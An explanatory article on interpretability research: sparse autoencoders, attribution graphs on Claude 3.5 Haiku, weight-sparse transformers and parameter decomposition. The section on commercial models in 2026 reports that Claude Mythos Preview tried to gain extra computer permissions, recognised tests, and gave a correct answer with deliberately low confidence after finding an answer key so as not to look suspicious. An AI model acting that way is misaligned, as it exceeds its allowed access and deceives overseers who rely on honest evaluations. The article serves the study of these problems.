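Without the penalty, many descriptions would fit equally well. The three directions in the example add up to zero, so strengths of 1, 1, 0 and of 2, 2, 1 produce the same activation. Their penalties are 2λ and 5λ, so training favours the first description, which is correct if only A and B are present. If all three are present at equal strength, the description with the lowest penalty is that none is present.

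In 2024 Anthropic used sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a medium-sized commercial model. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that they found over 30 million features, including one for hedging or hesitating and one for genres of music that express discontent. Another AI system wrote many of the labels because there were too many features for people to label by hand. The features also affect behaviour. When the researchers amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, and 30 million is only 3 per cent of a billion.

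### A model built from features

A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one place in the model without explaining how the model computed them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore used transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, so that their features can take the place of the layer's neurons. They chose a version called a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. The output of layer ℓ is then a sum over the features *a* of all layers up to ℓ:

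$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Cross-layer transcoders shorten explanations. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version put them all in the first layer. The shorter explanation may be wrong if the model actually builds up the signal step by step.

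Ameisen and colleagues call a model with these features in place of its neurons a replacement model. They built one with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and tested it on prompts where the original predicted the correct next token with less than 80 per cent confidence. The two models had the same most likely next token half the time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024, they trained up to 30 million features. On average, 235 of these are active on a token, and the reconstruction error is 21.7 per cent. For the 18-layer model, an average of 88 features were active and the error was 11.5 per cent, although the two sets of features were also trained on different data.

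A replacement that agrees with the original model half the time is a poor basis for explaining it. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add the difference between the features' output and the neurons' real output as a fixed error term, and copy the attention patterns from the original model instead of computing new ones. These corrections make the outputs match exactly, but only on that prompt.

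They then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the input tokens, active features, error terms and possible outputs. Each arrow's strength is the source's activation times the weight from source to target. For example, a feature with activation 3 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1.5 to its target's input. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming arrows.

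### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, or it could first work out that Dallas is in Texas. The graph suggests that it does both:

1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
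2. Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital.
3. The Texas features and the naming-a-capital features together activate features that promote "Austin".
4. A shortcut also leads from Dallas to "Austin" without going through Texas.

Each step involves a group of features that the researchers assembled by hand. They tested the account on the real model by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. In the most telling test, they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

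Some of this agreement is automatic. The intervention holds the model's activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's answers, which their method does not force to match.

The same model adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Another estimates the sum as about 92, and together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. But when they suppressed the features for a final 9, it answered 91, whereas adding 6 and 6 would have given a final 2.

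The graph also contains features for particular pairs of digits, such as "6 plus 9", and a short argument shows why the model needs something of the kind. A feature's input is a sum of one contribution from each number, so

$$p(1,4)+p(2,3)=p(1,3)+p(2,4)$$

where *p*(*a*, *b*) is the feature's input for *a* + *b*, measured from its threshold. A feature for "the sum is 5" would need both terms on the left to be positive. At least one term on the right would then be positive too, and the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature can therefore detect a sum directly from the two numbers, and the model has to go through an intermediate step.

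Two-digit addition has only 10,000 problems, so the researchers could plot each feature's response to all of them. The plots revealed many mistakes in labels they had based on ordinary text. For instance, they had labelled a "6 plus 9" feature as "sum ends in 5", because a 5 tended to follow in the examples. They expect labels to be even less reliable for vaguer concepts, such as the many degrees of refusal, where nobody can check every case.

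### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. The examples they published are successes, which they call a biased sample, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is the size of the graphs, which can have millions of arrows even for short prompts. Ameisen and colleagues prune them, typically to a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the arrows. For a prompt that asks the 18-layer model to complete an acronym, stricter pruning had this effect:

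| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The score is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that the graph still accounts for after pruning. A reader can have either a graph that fits on a page or one that is nearly complete. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

The error terms are a more serious gap because nobody can interpret them or trace where they come from. In one example, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder was trained on more ordinary text, and it did worst on the kind of input a safety researcher would want to understand.

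Copying the attention patterns also leaves unexplained why attention heads attend where they do. For the text about Aunt Sally, the graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not how the induction head found it. When the model picks option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer to the label "(B)" but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Researchers working by hand on GPT-2 Small and Chinchilla had at least partly explained where such heads attend, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method can be a step backwards in this respect.

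*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention to the graphs four months later. Attention depends on pairs of features, one at the token that attends and one at the token it attends to. If each token has 235 active features, a single head could have up to about 55,000 pairs for two tokens.

The graphs also show only active features, although a model's answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has features that make it decline to answer, and familiar names suppress them. The researchers had to compare a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" to find these features.

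A larger dictionary reduces reconstruction errors, but it also tends to split features into narrower ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features became less general as the dictionary grew. Researchers compensate by grouping features by hand, which is slow and makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

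Even a complete graph would describe only the replacement model, which might reach the same output as the original by a different route. Gao and colleagues raise this objection, arguing that the circuits may partly reflect the researchers' choice of abstractions. Ameisen and colleagues measured the problem by making the same change in both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries made this slightly worse. Small errors also grew with depth in the proofs about small transformers.

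### Hundreds of trillions of connections

A graph for one prompt does not say what the model will do on the next. To get an account that covers every input, as computer code does, one would have to list the connections between features independently of any prompt. Part of each connection is the same on every prompt. It is the overlap between what the earlier feature writes and what the later one reads:

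$$V_{st}=\Big\langle \sum_{\ell} d_s^{\,\ell},\ e_t\Big\rangle$$

Here *d* is the direction that feature *s* writes to each layer on the way, and *e* is the direction that feature *t* reads. Ameisen and colleagues call this a virtual weight.

Thirty million features form about (3 × 10⁷)²/2 = 450 trillion pairs. Storing their virtual weights at two bytes each would take 900 terabytes. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, worry that researchers will eventually need billions of features. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, so one billion features would form about 500,000 trillion pairs.

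Most of these weights cannot all be meaningful, since the model computes with far fewer numbers. Suppose a network has to pass on features A, B and C unchanged, using the two dimensions from before. If *W* has the three directions as its columns, the virtual weights are

$$W^{\top}W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&1&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The entries of 1 perform the task. The entries of −½ make it look as if A suppresses B and C, although the task doesn't require this. They are interference weights, and they exist only because three directions have to share two dimensions.

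In this example the real connections are larger than the interference, so one could keep the larger ones and ignore the rest. Olah and colleagues built a more realistic toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, in which real connections and interference overlap in size. They also trained two copies of a simpler network from different random numbers. The real connections were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference in one was unrelated to that in the other. Comparing copies can therefore distinguish the two, but for a large language model it would mean training the whole model again.

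A cheaper method is to check which features are active together. Many of Haiku's virtual weights join two features that never coincided in millions of tokens, so these weights had no effect. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

$$V_{st}\times\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}$$

After this adjustment, the strongest connections for a feature that promotes naming a game made much more sense. But the adjustment misses suppression. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so their connection scores zero. The features that stop Haiku from declining to answer act through connections of this kind.

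The description would still be long after removing all the interference, judging by the Transformer Circuits Thread note on the one-layer language model. The researchers sampled 7,765 of the model's 331 million connections and estimated that 2.4 per cent of the total, about 8 million, would be enough to preserve 90 per cent of the total benefit. That is nearly three times the number of parameters in the model. Preserving 99 per cent would take about 45 million connections.

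Listing connections works better on a narrow subject. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features are prominent in two-digit addition, and most of the connections among them make sense. For example, features for sums ending in 5 receive input from the features for "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 8".

Attribution graphs similarly reduce the problem by restricting the analysis to one prompt. A 20-token prompt with 235 active features per token has at most about 11 million pairs of features instead of 450 trillion, and the graph leaves out connections to inactive features. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding interference was their primary reason for studying such graphs. But covering all behaviour requires a graph for every prompt, and the number of prompts is exponentially large, which is what made reading the weights attractive in the first place.

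It's also unclear whether we can ignore interference when judging safety. These connections are part of the model, and Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. The researchers think the connections probably matter little for a model's aims, but aren't fully convinced.

### Whether full understanding is a sensible aim

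In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott say that the project rests on a mistake. They write that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can work with an explanation of about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. Such an explanation would compress the model by a factor of a billion. If this were possible, they argue, the model itself could have been far smaller. Longer explanations that keep only the main features would lose the rare cases that no simple rule covers, where they say risks often arise.

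Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather treat models as complex systems. Meteorologists do not track every molecule in the atmosphere, and psychologists do not explain behaviour neuron by neuron. They recommend looking for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and changing those patterns directly. They also cite the field's record, including Google DeepMind's decision in March 2025 to cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after disappointing results. In one test, the autoencoders were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

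The argument about compression is convincing against anyone who hopes to explain a network in a paragraph, but Olah has never expected to do that. He and his co-authors on the toy models paper ask for decomposability, meaning that people can understand each feature without keeping the rest in mind. Even so, ten-word labels for 30 million features would come to 300 million words, or about ten years of full-time reading, and would not explain how the features connect. Software would have to do most of the reading, and people would have to trust it.

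The point about rare cases is harder to answer. Pruning removes many small contributions, and the scrambled malware request shows that the error terms can dominate on unusual inputs. Better dictionaries may reduce this problem, but nobody has shown that they would remove it.

Amodei had made the optimistic case a month earlier. He hopes for something like an MRI scan that would reveal a model's tendency to deceive or seek power, and he would bet strongly that it will arrive within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. As evidence he cites an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others found it, some of them using interpretability tools. He worries that models may become extremely powerful before the scan is ready.

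Hendrycks and Hiscott note that an MRI scan does not trace thoughts neuron by neuron, and a tool that detects most problems does not require a full account of the model. Supporters and critics of the search for features and circuits want fairly similar instruments, and disagree mainly about whether that search is a good way to build them. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) observes that people in the field are used to scepticism and outright dismissal, even as its successes multiply.

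Both aims still appear in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). They list six research orientations, including an "ambitious" one that seeks complete understanding and a "pragmatic" one that measures progress on stand-in tasks for safety. They say it is still unclear whether current methods are good enough to deal with the failures that ordinary testing misses.

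### Commercial models in 2026

In practice, work on commercial models has moved towards the pragmatic side. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a blogger's overview of the field, researchers gave up on finding one technique that would explain everything. Different teams had mapped the same model and got different features, and a feature labelled "God" could turn out to respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no such connection. Researchers now combine several partial tools. The overview describes how Anthropic used them in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview:

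- A linear probe, which measures activity along a single direction, suggested that the model knew it was being tested in 8 to 17 per cent of cases.
- A sparse autoencoder showed features for security risks and unsafe code when the model tried to gain extra permissions on its computer. Suppressing these features made the model more aggressive, apparently because it also used them to hold back.
- A second AI model, trained to describe activations in words, examined a case in which Mythos had come across an answer key. Its description was that Mythos chose to give the right answer with low confidence because high confidence would look suspicious.

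The sparse autoencoder's features had reasonable labels, but nobody could tell from the labels which way the features would push the model's behaviour.

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into readable text and are trained by reconstructing the activations from that text. For one couplet, the method indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 had settled on "rabbit" as its rhyme well before the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues had found the same kind of planning in Haiku, where features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, but they found such planning features in only about half the poems they tried. A written description is much easier to use than a graph, but it comes from another network that nobody can read, and it may be a guess.

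Another recent tool, the Jacobian lens, gives somewhat more general results. For each word, it averages over about a thousand prompts to find the direction in a layer that most increases the chance of the model producing that word later. When Claude has to name the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, the direction for "France" is active, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. If researchers replace it with the direction for "China", the answer changes to China's currency. The test resembles the swap of Texas for California but does not need a dictionary of millions of features.

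A note in the May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing it will steer behaviour. This method uses information from the weights, while the other tools mostly read activations and so describe what happens on inputs that somebody has run. Some researchers now think that one should split up the weights rather than the activations.

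Outsiders can check little of this on Claude. Anthropic does not publish the weights, and computing an attribution graph requires access to the model's internals, which a chat window does not provide. They can explore the graphs Anthropic has put online, but cannot make graphs for their own prompts.

They can do so for models whose weights are public, using software that Anthropic released with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Training the transcoder takes most of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one high-end graphics processor. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and three times as much training text, they estimate about 3,800 hours, which is 18 times as long for a model 4.5 times as large.

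## Transformers trained to have few non-zero weights

A dictionary of features gives only an approximate description of a model that has already been trained. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained small language models with nearly all their weights set to zero, which they published in November 2025. Each neuron in these models has at most a few dozen connections, rather than the thousands in an ordinary transformer, and someone who knows what the connections join may be able to read them one at a time.

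### How training removes weights

The models resemble GPT-2, usually with eight layers and a list of 2,048 numbers for each token. Each position in this list is a *residual channel*. The training data was Python code written by larger OpenAI models.

After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If it keeps half of the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and 0.02, they become 0.9, 0, 0.4 and 0. A weight set to zero can come back, because the next step adjusts the zeros too, and the program keeps any that grow large enough. The share of weights it keeps shrinks gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is left.

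The limit on non-zero weights does not apply to one part of the model, a table that adds a fixed score to each possible next token depending on the current token. With this table, the sparse weights do not need to memorise which tokens often follow which. For a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but each has a simple meaning.

### The size of the circuits

The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right continuation a probability of about 86 per cent. The nodes of these circuits are much smaller than attention heads. Each is a single neuron, a single channel within a head, or a single read from or write to a residual channel. An edge is one non-zero weight between two nodes. To search for a circuit, the researchers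 trained an on/off switch for every node and held each node that was off at its average activation over the training data.

Circuits from a sparse model had, on average across the tasks, about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits from a dense model (one without forced zeros) with the same pretraining loss. Disabling a circuit's nodes while leaving the rest of the model intact severely harmed performance on the task.

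Counting edges favours sparse models, though. If each of 100 nodes connects to each of another 100, there are 10,000 edges. Setting 90 per cent of the weights to zero leaves 1,000 edges, but a reader still has 200 nodes to interpret. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70 or 90 per cent of an image classifier's weights. The circuits for recognising a class then contained about a third and a ninth as many weights, respectively, but slightly more nodes.

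Zhang removed weights after training, so the result may not apply to models that are sparse from the start. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the language-model experiment with models trained on simple stories, and measured circuit size by the number of nodes. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two tasks. On the third task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and the difference was smaller.

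### A circuit that closes strings

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine edges:

1. The opening mark activates one of two neurons in the first layer. Neuron 863 responds to double marks and neuron 2790 to single ones.
2. Both neurons write to residual channels 985 and 460. Channel 985 becomes positive after either kind of mark, so it records that a string has opened. Channel 460 becomes positive after a double mark and negative after a single one.
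3. When the string is about to end, an attention head in a later layer looks for a token with a high value in channel 985 and finds the opening mark. It copies the value of channel 460 from there.
4. The head writes the result to channel 83, which is positive inside double-quoted strings and negative inside single-quoted ones. This raises the score of the matching closing mark.

The head's query is almost the same at every token. To check that they could treat it as constant, the researchers fixed it across all the training data. This raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero.

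The neurons and attention channels in this circuit have 41 connections, 32 of which serve some other purpose or none. Gao and colleagues think a reader could have found the circuit without starting from the task. They are less hopeful about a second circuit, which determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Its six channels have 283 connections, and the parts left out of the simplified description have another 1,217.

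The second circuit does let the researchers test their understanding of it. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Two open brackets give an average of 0.1 among 20 tokens, but only 0.02 among 100. The researchers therefore expected the model to close long nested lists with too few brackets, and the full model did. They also expected that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could make the model close a flat list with two brackets, and it did.

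The researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

### Two kinds of size

The size of a sparse model can mean its total number of weights or the number that are not zero. Gao and colleagues trained models with 0.9 to 14.8 million non-zero weights and 7.4 million to 1.9 billion weights in total. The two numbers had different effects:

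- With the total fixed, reducing the number of non-zero weights made circuits smaller but raised the pretraining loss.
- With the number of non-zero weights fixed, raising the total made circuits smaller and lowered the loss.

In the second comparison, the bigger network was both more capable and easier to read, contrary to what Kodner and colleagues' work would suggest. It has the same number of connections spread over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer. There are also more possible places for connections to form during training.

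More capable models will probably need more non-zero weights, but the researchers could not keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of them, which is fewer than GPT-2 Small has. Barez and colleagues still described this limit as a challenge in November 2026. Even below it, the average circuit had hundreds or thousands of edges, so the one that closes strings is unusually simple. Training for longer lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, which suggests that greater capability can make a network harder to interpret even when its size stays the same.

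### The cost of zeros

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar capability, both in training and in use. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered weights do not form blocks, so a program must either multiply all the zeros or skip them using slower units. On Nvidia's H100, the units built for multiplying blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues found the slower units worthwhile only when fewer than 1 per cent of the weights were non-zero.

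Training also requires extra computation and memory. To decide which weights to keep, the program computes an adjustment for every weight, including the zeros, and stores running averages of past adjustments. The computation and memory required depend on the total number of weights, which has to grow to make circuits simpler.

The researchers see room for improvement, but they conclude that sparse models will probably never be as efficient as dense ones, and that training an interpretable frontier model this way will be infeasible. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the loss of efficiency "terrible" but notes that weight sparsity gives a straightforward guarantee that the model has few connections and no interference weights.

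### Whether the small circuits are real

A small, readable circuit can misrepresent the model. Drori ran the circuit search on a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95 per cent accuracy, while the real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about ten nodes. There was no reason for the model to learn the nonsense rule, so the search had apparently built a new mechanism from the model's parts.

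Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". In the examples given to the search, one person was always male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not fit the second name. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81 per cent of the time, but many of the 77 circuits from repeated searches were almost always wrong. For those sentences, predictions based on one of these circuits would usually be the opposite of what the model does.

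Drori blames the search, not the sparse training. The search replaced deleted activations with zeros, which usually gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages, as Gao and colleagues did, but Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful ones. Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits do not fully pass a stricter test, in which deleted activations are replaced with any value they take in the training data. The 16-fold reduction is therefore good evidence that small circuits can do the tasks, but weaker evidence that the models use such circuits.

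### When does a single weight matter?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid choosing a task. They take one non-zero weight at a time and ask whether a short description can say when it matters, over the whole range of text that the model was trained on. An automated pipeline does the work:

1. It sets the weight to zero, runs the model on a body of text and records how much each prediction changes.
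2. It shows the most affected passages to a large language model, which writes 100 short Python functions. Each function is a guess at what the passages have in common.
3. It restores the weight only where a function returns "true", and measures how much of the lost performance comes back.
4. It restores the weight only where the function returns "false", and measures again.

If L is the original loss, L₀ the loss without the weight, and L_true and L_false the losses in steps 3 and 4, then

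$$\text{recovery}=\frac{L_0-L_{\text{true}}}{L_0-L},\qquad \text{inverse}=\frac{L_0-L_{\text{false}}}{L_0-L}$$

The function's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, and the weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least 0.75. The function may return "true" for at most half of the tokens, because one that always returned "true" would recover all the lost performance without explaining what the weight does. A function that picked 30 per cent of the tokens at random would score about 0.3. For one weight in the OpenAI code model, the function returns "true" when the current token is "import" or "from". Restoring the weight at those tokens brought back all the lost performance, and restoring it only at the other tokens brought back none.

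The researchers then tested each weight's best function on text that had played no part in choosing it. They did this for weights from the layers of hidden neurons in four models. The stricter test requires a reliably high average score over ten new samples of text:

| Model | Interpretable on one new sample | Interpretable on the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's code model (sparse) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
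| Drori's story model (sparse) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's story model (dense) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives the share for sparse models as 12 to 31 per cent, which lies between the results of the two tests. The best comparison is between the two story models, because they have the same architecture. The percentages varied by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the functions, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

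Most non-zero weights failed even in the sparse models, for several possible reasons. Many hardly affect the output, like the long tail of small weights in InceptionV1. In the sparse story model, one neuron responds to verbs such as "whispered", and 66 of its 86 non-zero input weights had effects too small to measure reliably. Other weights may matter under conditions that the functions cannot express, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the functions could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could use tokens up to eight positions back.

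Some weights may also have several unrelated uses. Even among the weights with large effects, only about a quarter passed the stricter test. The rest may still be interpretable, but the failures mean that nobody can yet read most of a sparse model's non-zero weights one by one. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim correctly say that the great majority of all the parameters are interpretable, but this is because the zeros need no explanation, so we learn little from it about how the model works.

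Even a weight that passes is not fully explained, because the function describes only when the weight matters, not what it computes. Still, examining single weights can reveal distinctions that a neuron's label leaves out. For example, one neuron in the code model seems to detect numbers in general, but some of its nine input weights matter for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers.

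### From sparse models to dense ones

Since sparse models are unlikely to replace dense ones, much of their value depends on whether they help explain dense models. Gao and colleagues tried to link the two by training a sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model at every layer. A computation can then start in one model and finish in the other, and training pushes the resulting predictions to match the dense model's.

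To test the link, they gave a four-layer dense model a double-quoted string. They shifted the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark towards its value for single marks, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect. These results show that the dense model represents the type of quotation mark in a form that the bridge can translate, but not that it uses a similar circuit to choose the closing mark.

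Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared circuits in dense and sparse versions of a transformer with 416 million parameters, trained to predict steps in formal proofs. In the sparse version, 75 per cent of the weights were zero. Sheng and Fu grouped each circuit's connections by properties such as layer and type, and compared the ten strongest groups. The overlap was 0.163 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.155 expected by chance. They also compared the most important attention heads, but many heads had equal scores, so the overlap depended on how ties were broken. It was 0.666 when ties were broken by the heads' order in the model, and 0.028 when they were broken at random.

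The low overlap between heads is weak evidence by itself that the circuits differ, because two networks can have the same heads in a different order. The groups of connections do not depend on that order, so they are better evidence, although their overlap was above chance at other levels of sparsity. In one example that Sheng and Fu examined closely, both models followed the same broad route from input to output but used different parts. A sparse model may therefore suggest what kind of mechanism to look for in a dense model without showing where it is.

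If dense models are compressed versions of larger sparse ones, as the theory of superposition suggests, the relation between their parts should be complicated but not arbitrary. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, created such a case. They limited activations instead of weights, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer to be active for each token, and then trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate it. Each neuron in the smaller layer mixed about 150 of the original neurons, while each original neuron was spread over about 20 of the new ones. But this dense layer was trained to copy a sparse one, and a dense model that learns from text alone need not be a compressed version of any sparse model that researchers can train.

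Arora, Wu and colleagues question whether new units are always necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they report that the neurons of ordinary language models form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders produce.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing dense model and rewrites each weight matrix as the product of two matrices that contain many zeros. This creates intermediate units, each connected to a few inputs and a few outputs. A unit connected to ten inputs and ten outputs has only 20 weights but contributes to 100 entries of the original matrix.

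They converted all 48 weight matrices in GPT-2 Small's blocks, leaving 26.8 million non-zero weights. The converted model had a loss of 3.90, which fell to 3.44 after they fine-tuned those weights. A model trained to be sparse from the start, with about the same number of non-zero weights, reached 3.45. The conversion and fine-tuning used 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for the sparse training. Disabling circuits from the converted model did harm on all four tasks tested, whereas disabling circuits from the sparse-trained model did little or no harm on two of them.

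The conversion avoids most of the computation that sparse training requires, but it produces a much less sparse model. The converted matrices have about a third as many non-zero weights as the originals, whereas only one in 1,000 weights is non-zero in OpenAI's sparsest models. The fine-tuning also trained the converted model to predict text rather than imitate GPT-2, so its circuits may differ from those in GPT-2, which Yan and colleagues set out to explain.

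## Splitting a trained model's weights into simple parts

Parameter decomposition leaves a model's trained weights as they are. It writes them as a sum of parts, chosen so that the model needs only a few parts on any one input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), who introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. One part should hold that fact, even if it spreads over several layers, and removing the part should change nothing on inputs that do not involve it. They set three aims:

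- The parts add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few parts as possible on any given input.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

### The three aims on a small matrix

Take a matrix W that turns two inputs into two outputs, and suppose that every input is a multiple of (1, 1) or (1, −1). One way to split W is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}}_{S}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{D}$$

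S responds only to the sum of the inputs and D only to their difference. For the input (1, 1), S gives (4, 4) and D gives (0, 0), so S alone produces the network's output. For (1, −1), S gives (0, 0) and D gives (2, −2), so D alone produces it. Both parts are simple because they have rank one, the lowest possible for a nonzero matrix. Each responds to a single input direction and produces output along a single direction.

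Other splits miss one of the aims. For example, these two matrices also give the right outputs, the left one for (1, 1) and the right one for (1, −1):

$$L_1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad L_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\-2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

| Parts | Add up to W | Needed per input | Rank of each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and D | yes | 1 | 1 |
| W's top row and its bottom row | yes | 2 | 1 |
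| W as a single part | yes | 1 | 2 |
| L₁ and L₂ | no | 1 | 1 |

L₁ and L₂ amount to a lookup table unrelated to how W works. This is clear when both are left on, because together they turn (1, 1) into (6, 2), whereas S and D together still turn it into (4, 4).

The best split depends on the inputs. If these were multiples of (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, the network would need both S and D for each one, and splitting W into its two columns would be better. A matrix can also be split into more parts than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate features in superposition.

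### Parts as large as the whole network

Braun and colleagues called their method attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It starts with a fixed number of parts and trains them like this:

1. It runs the original network on an input.
2. It uses gradients to estimate how much each part affects the output.
3. It adds up the parts with the largest estimated effects and runs the network with only this sum as its weights.
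4. It adjusts those parts to bring the output closer to the original.

One penalty keeps the sum of all the parts close to the original weights, and another pushes each part towards a low rank. The researchers tested APD on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and it recovered those mechanisms with small errors. One of these networks computed more functions than it had neurons, and another spread each function over several layers.

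Each part has as many weights as the whole network, because a mechanism might involve any layer. A thousand parts therefore take a thousand times as much memory as the network. Users also had to guess how many parts an input needs, and APD worked only when they guessed about right.

### Smaller parts and random strengths

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix separately into rank-one parts, which they call subcomponents. A 768 × 768 matrix contains 589,824 numbers, but a rank-one part of it can be described with only 1,536, which are 768 for its reading direction and 768 for its writing direction. Mechanisms that span several matrices have to be put together from subcomponents afterwards.

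They also replaced the gradient estimates with a direct test. A helper network looks at each input and gives every subcomponent an importance *g* between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a strength

$$m=g+(1-g)\,r$$

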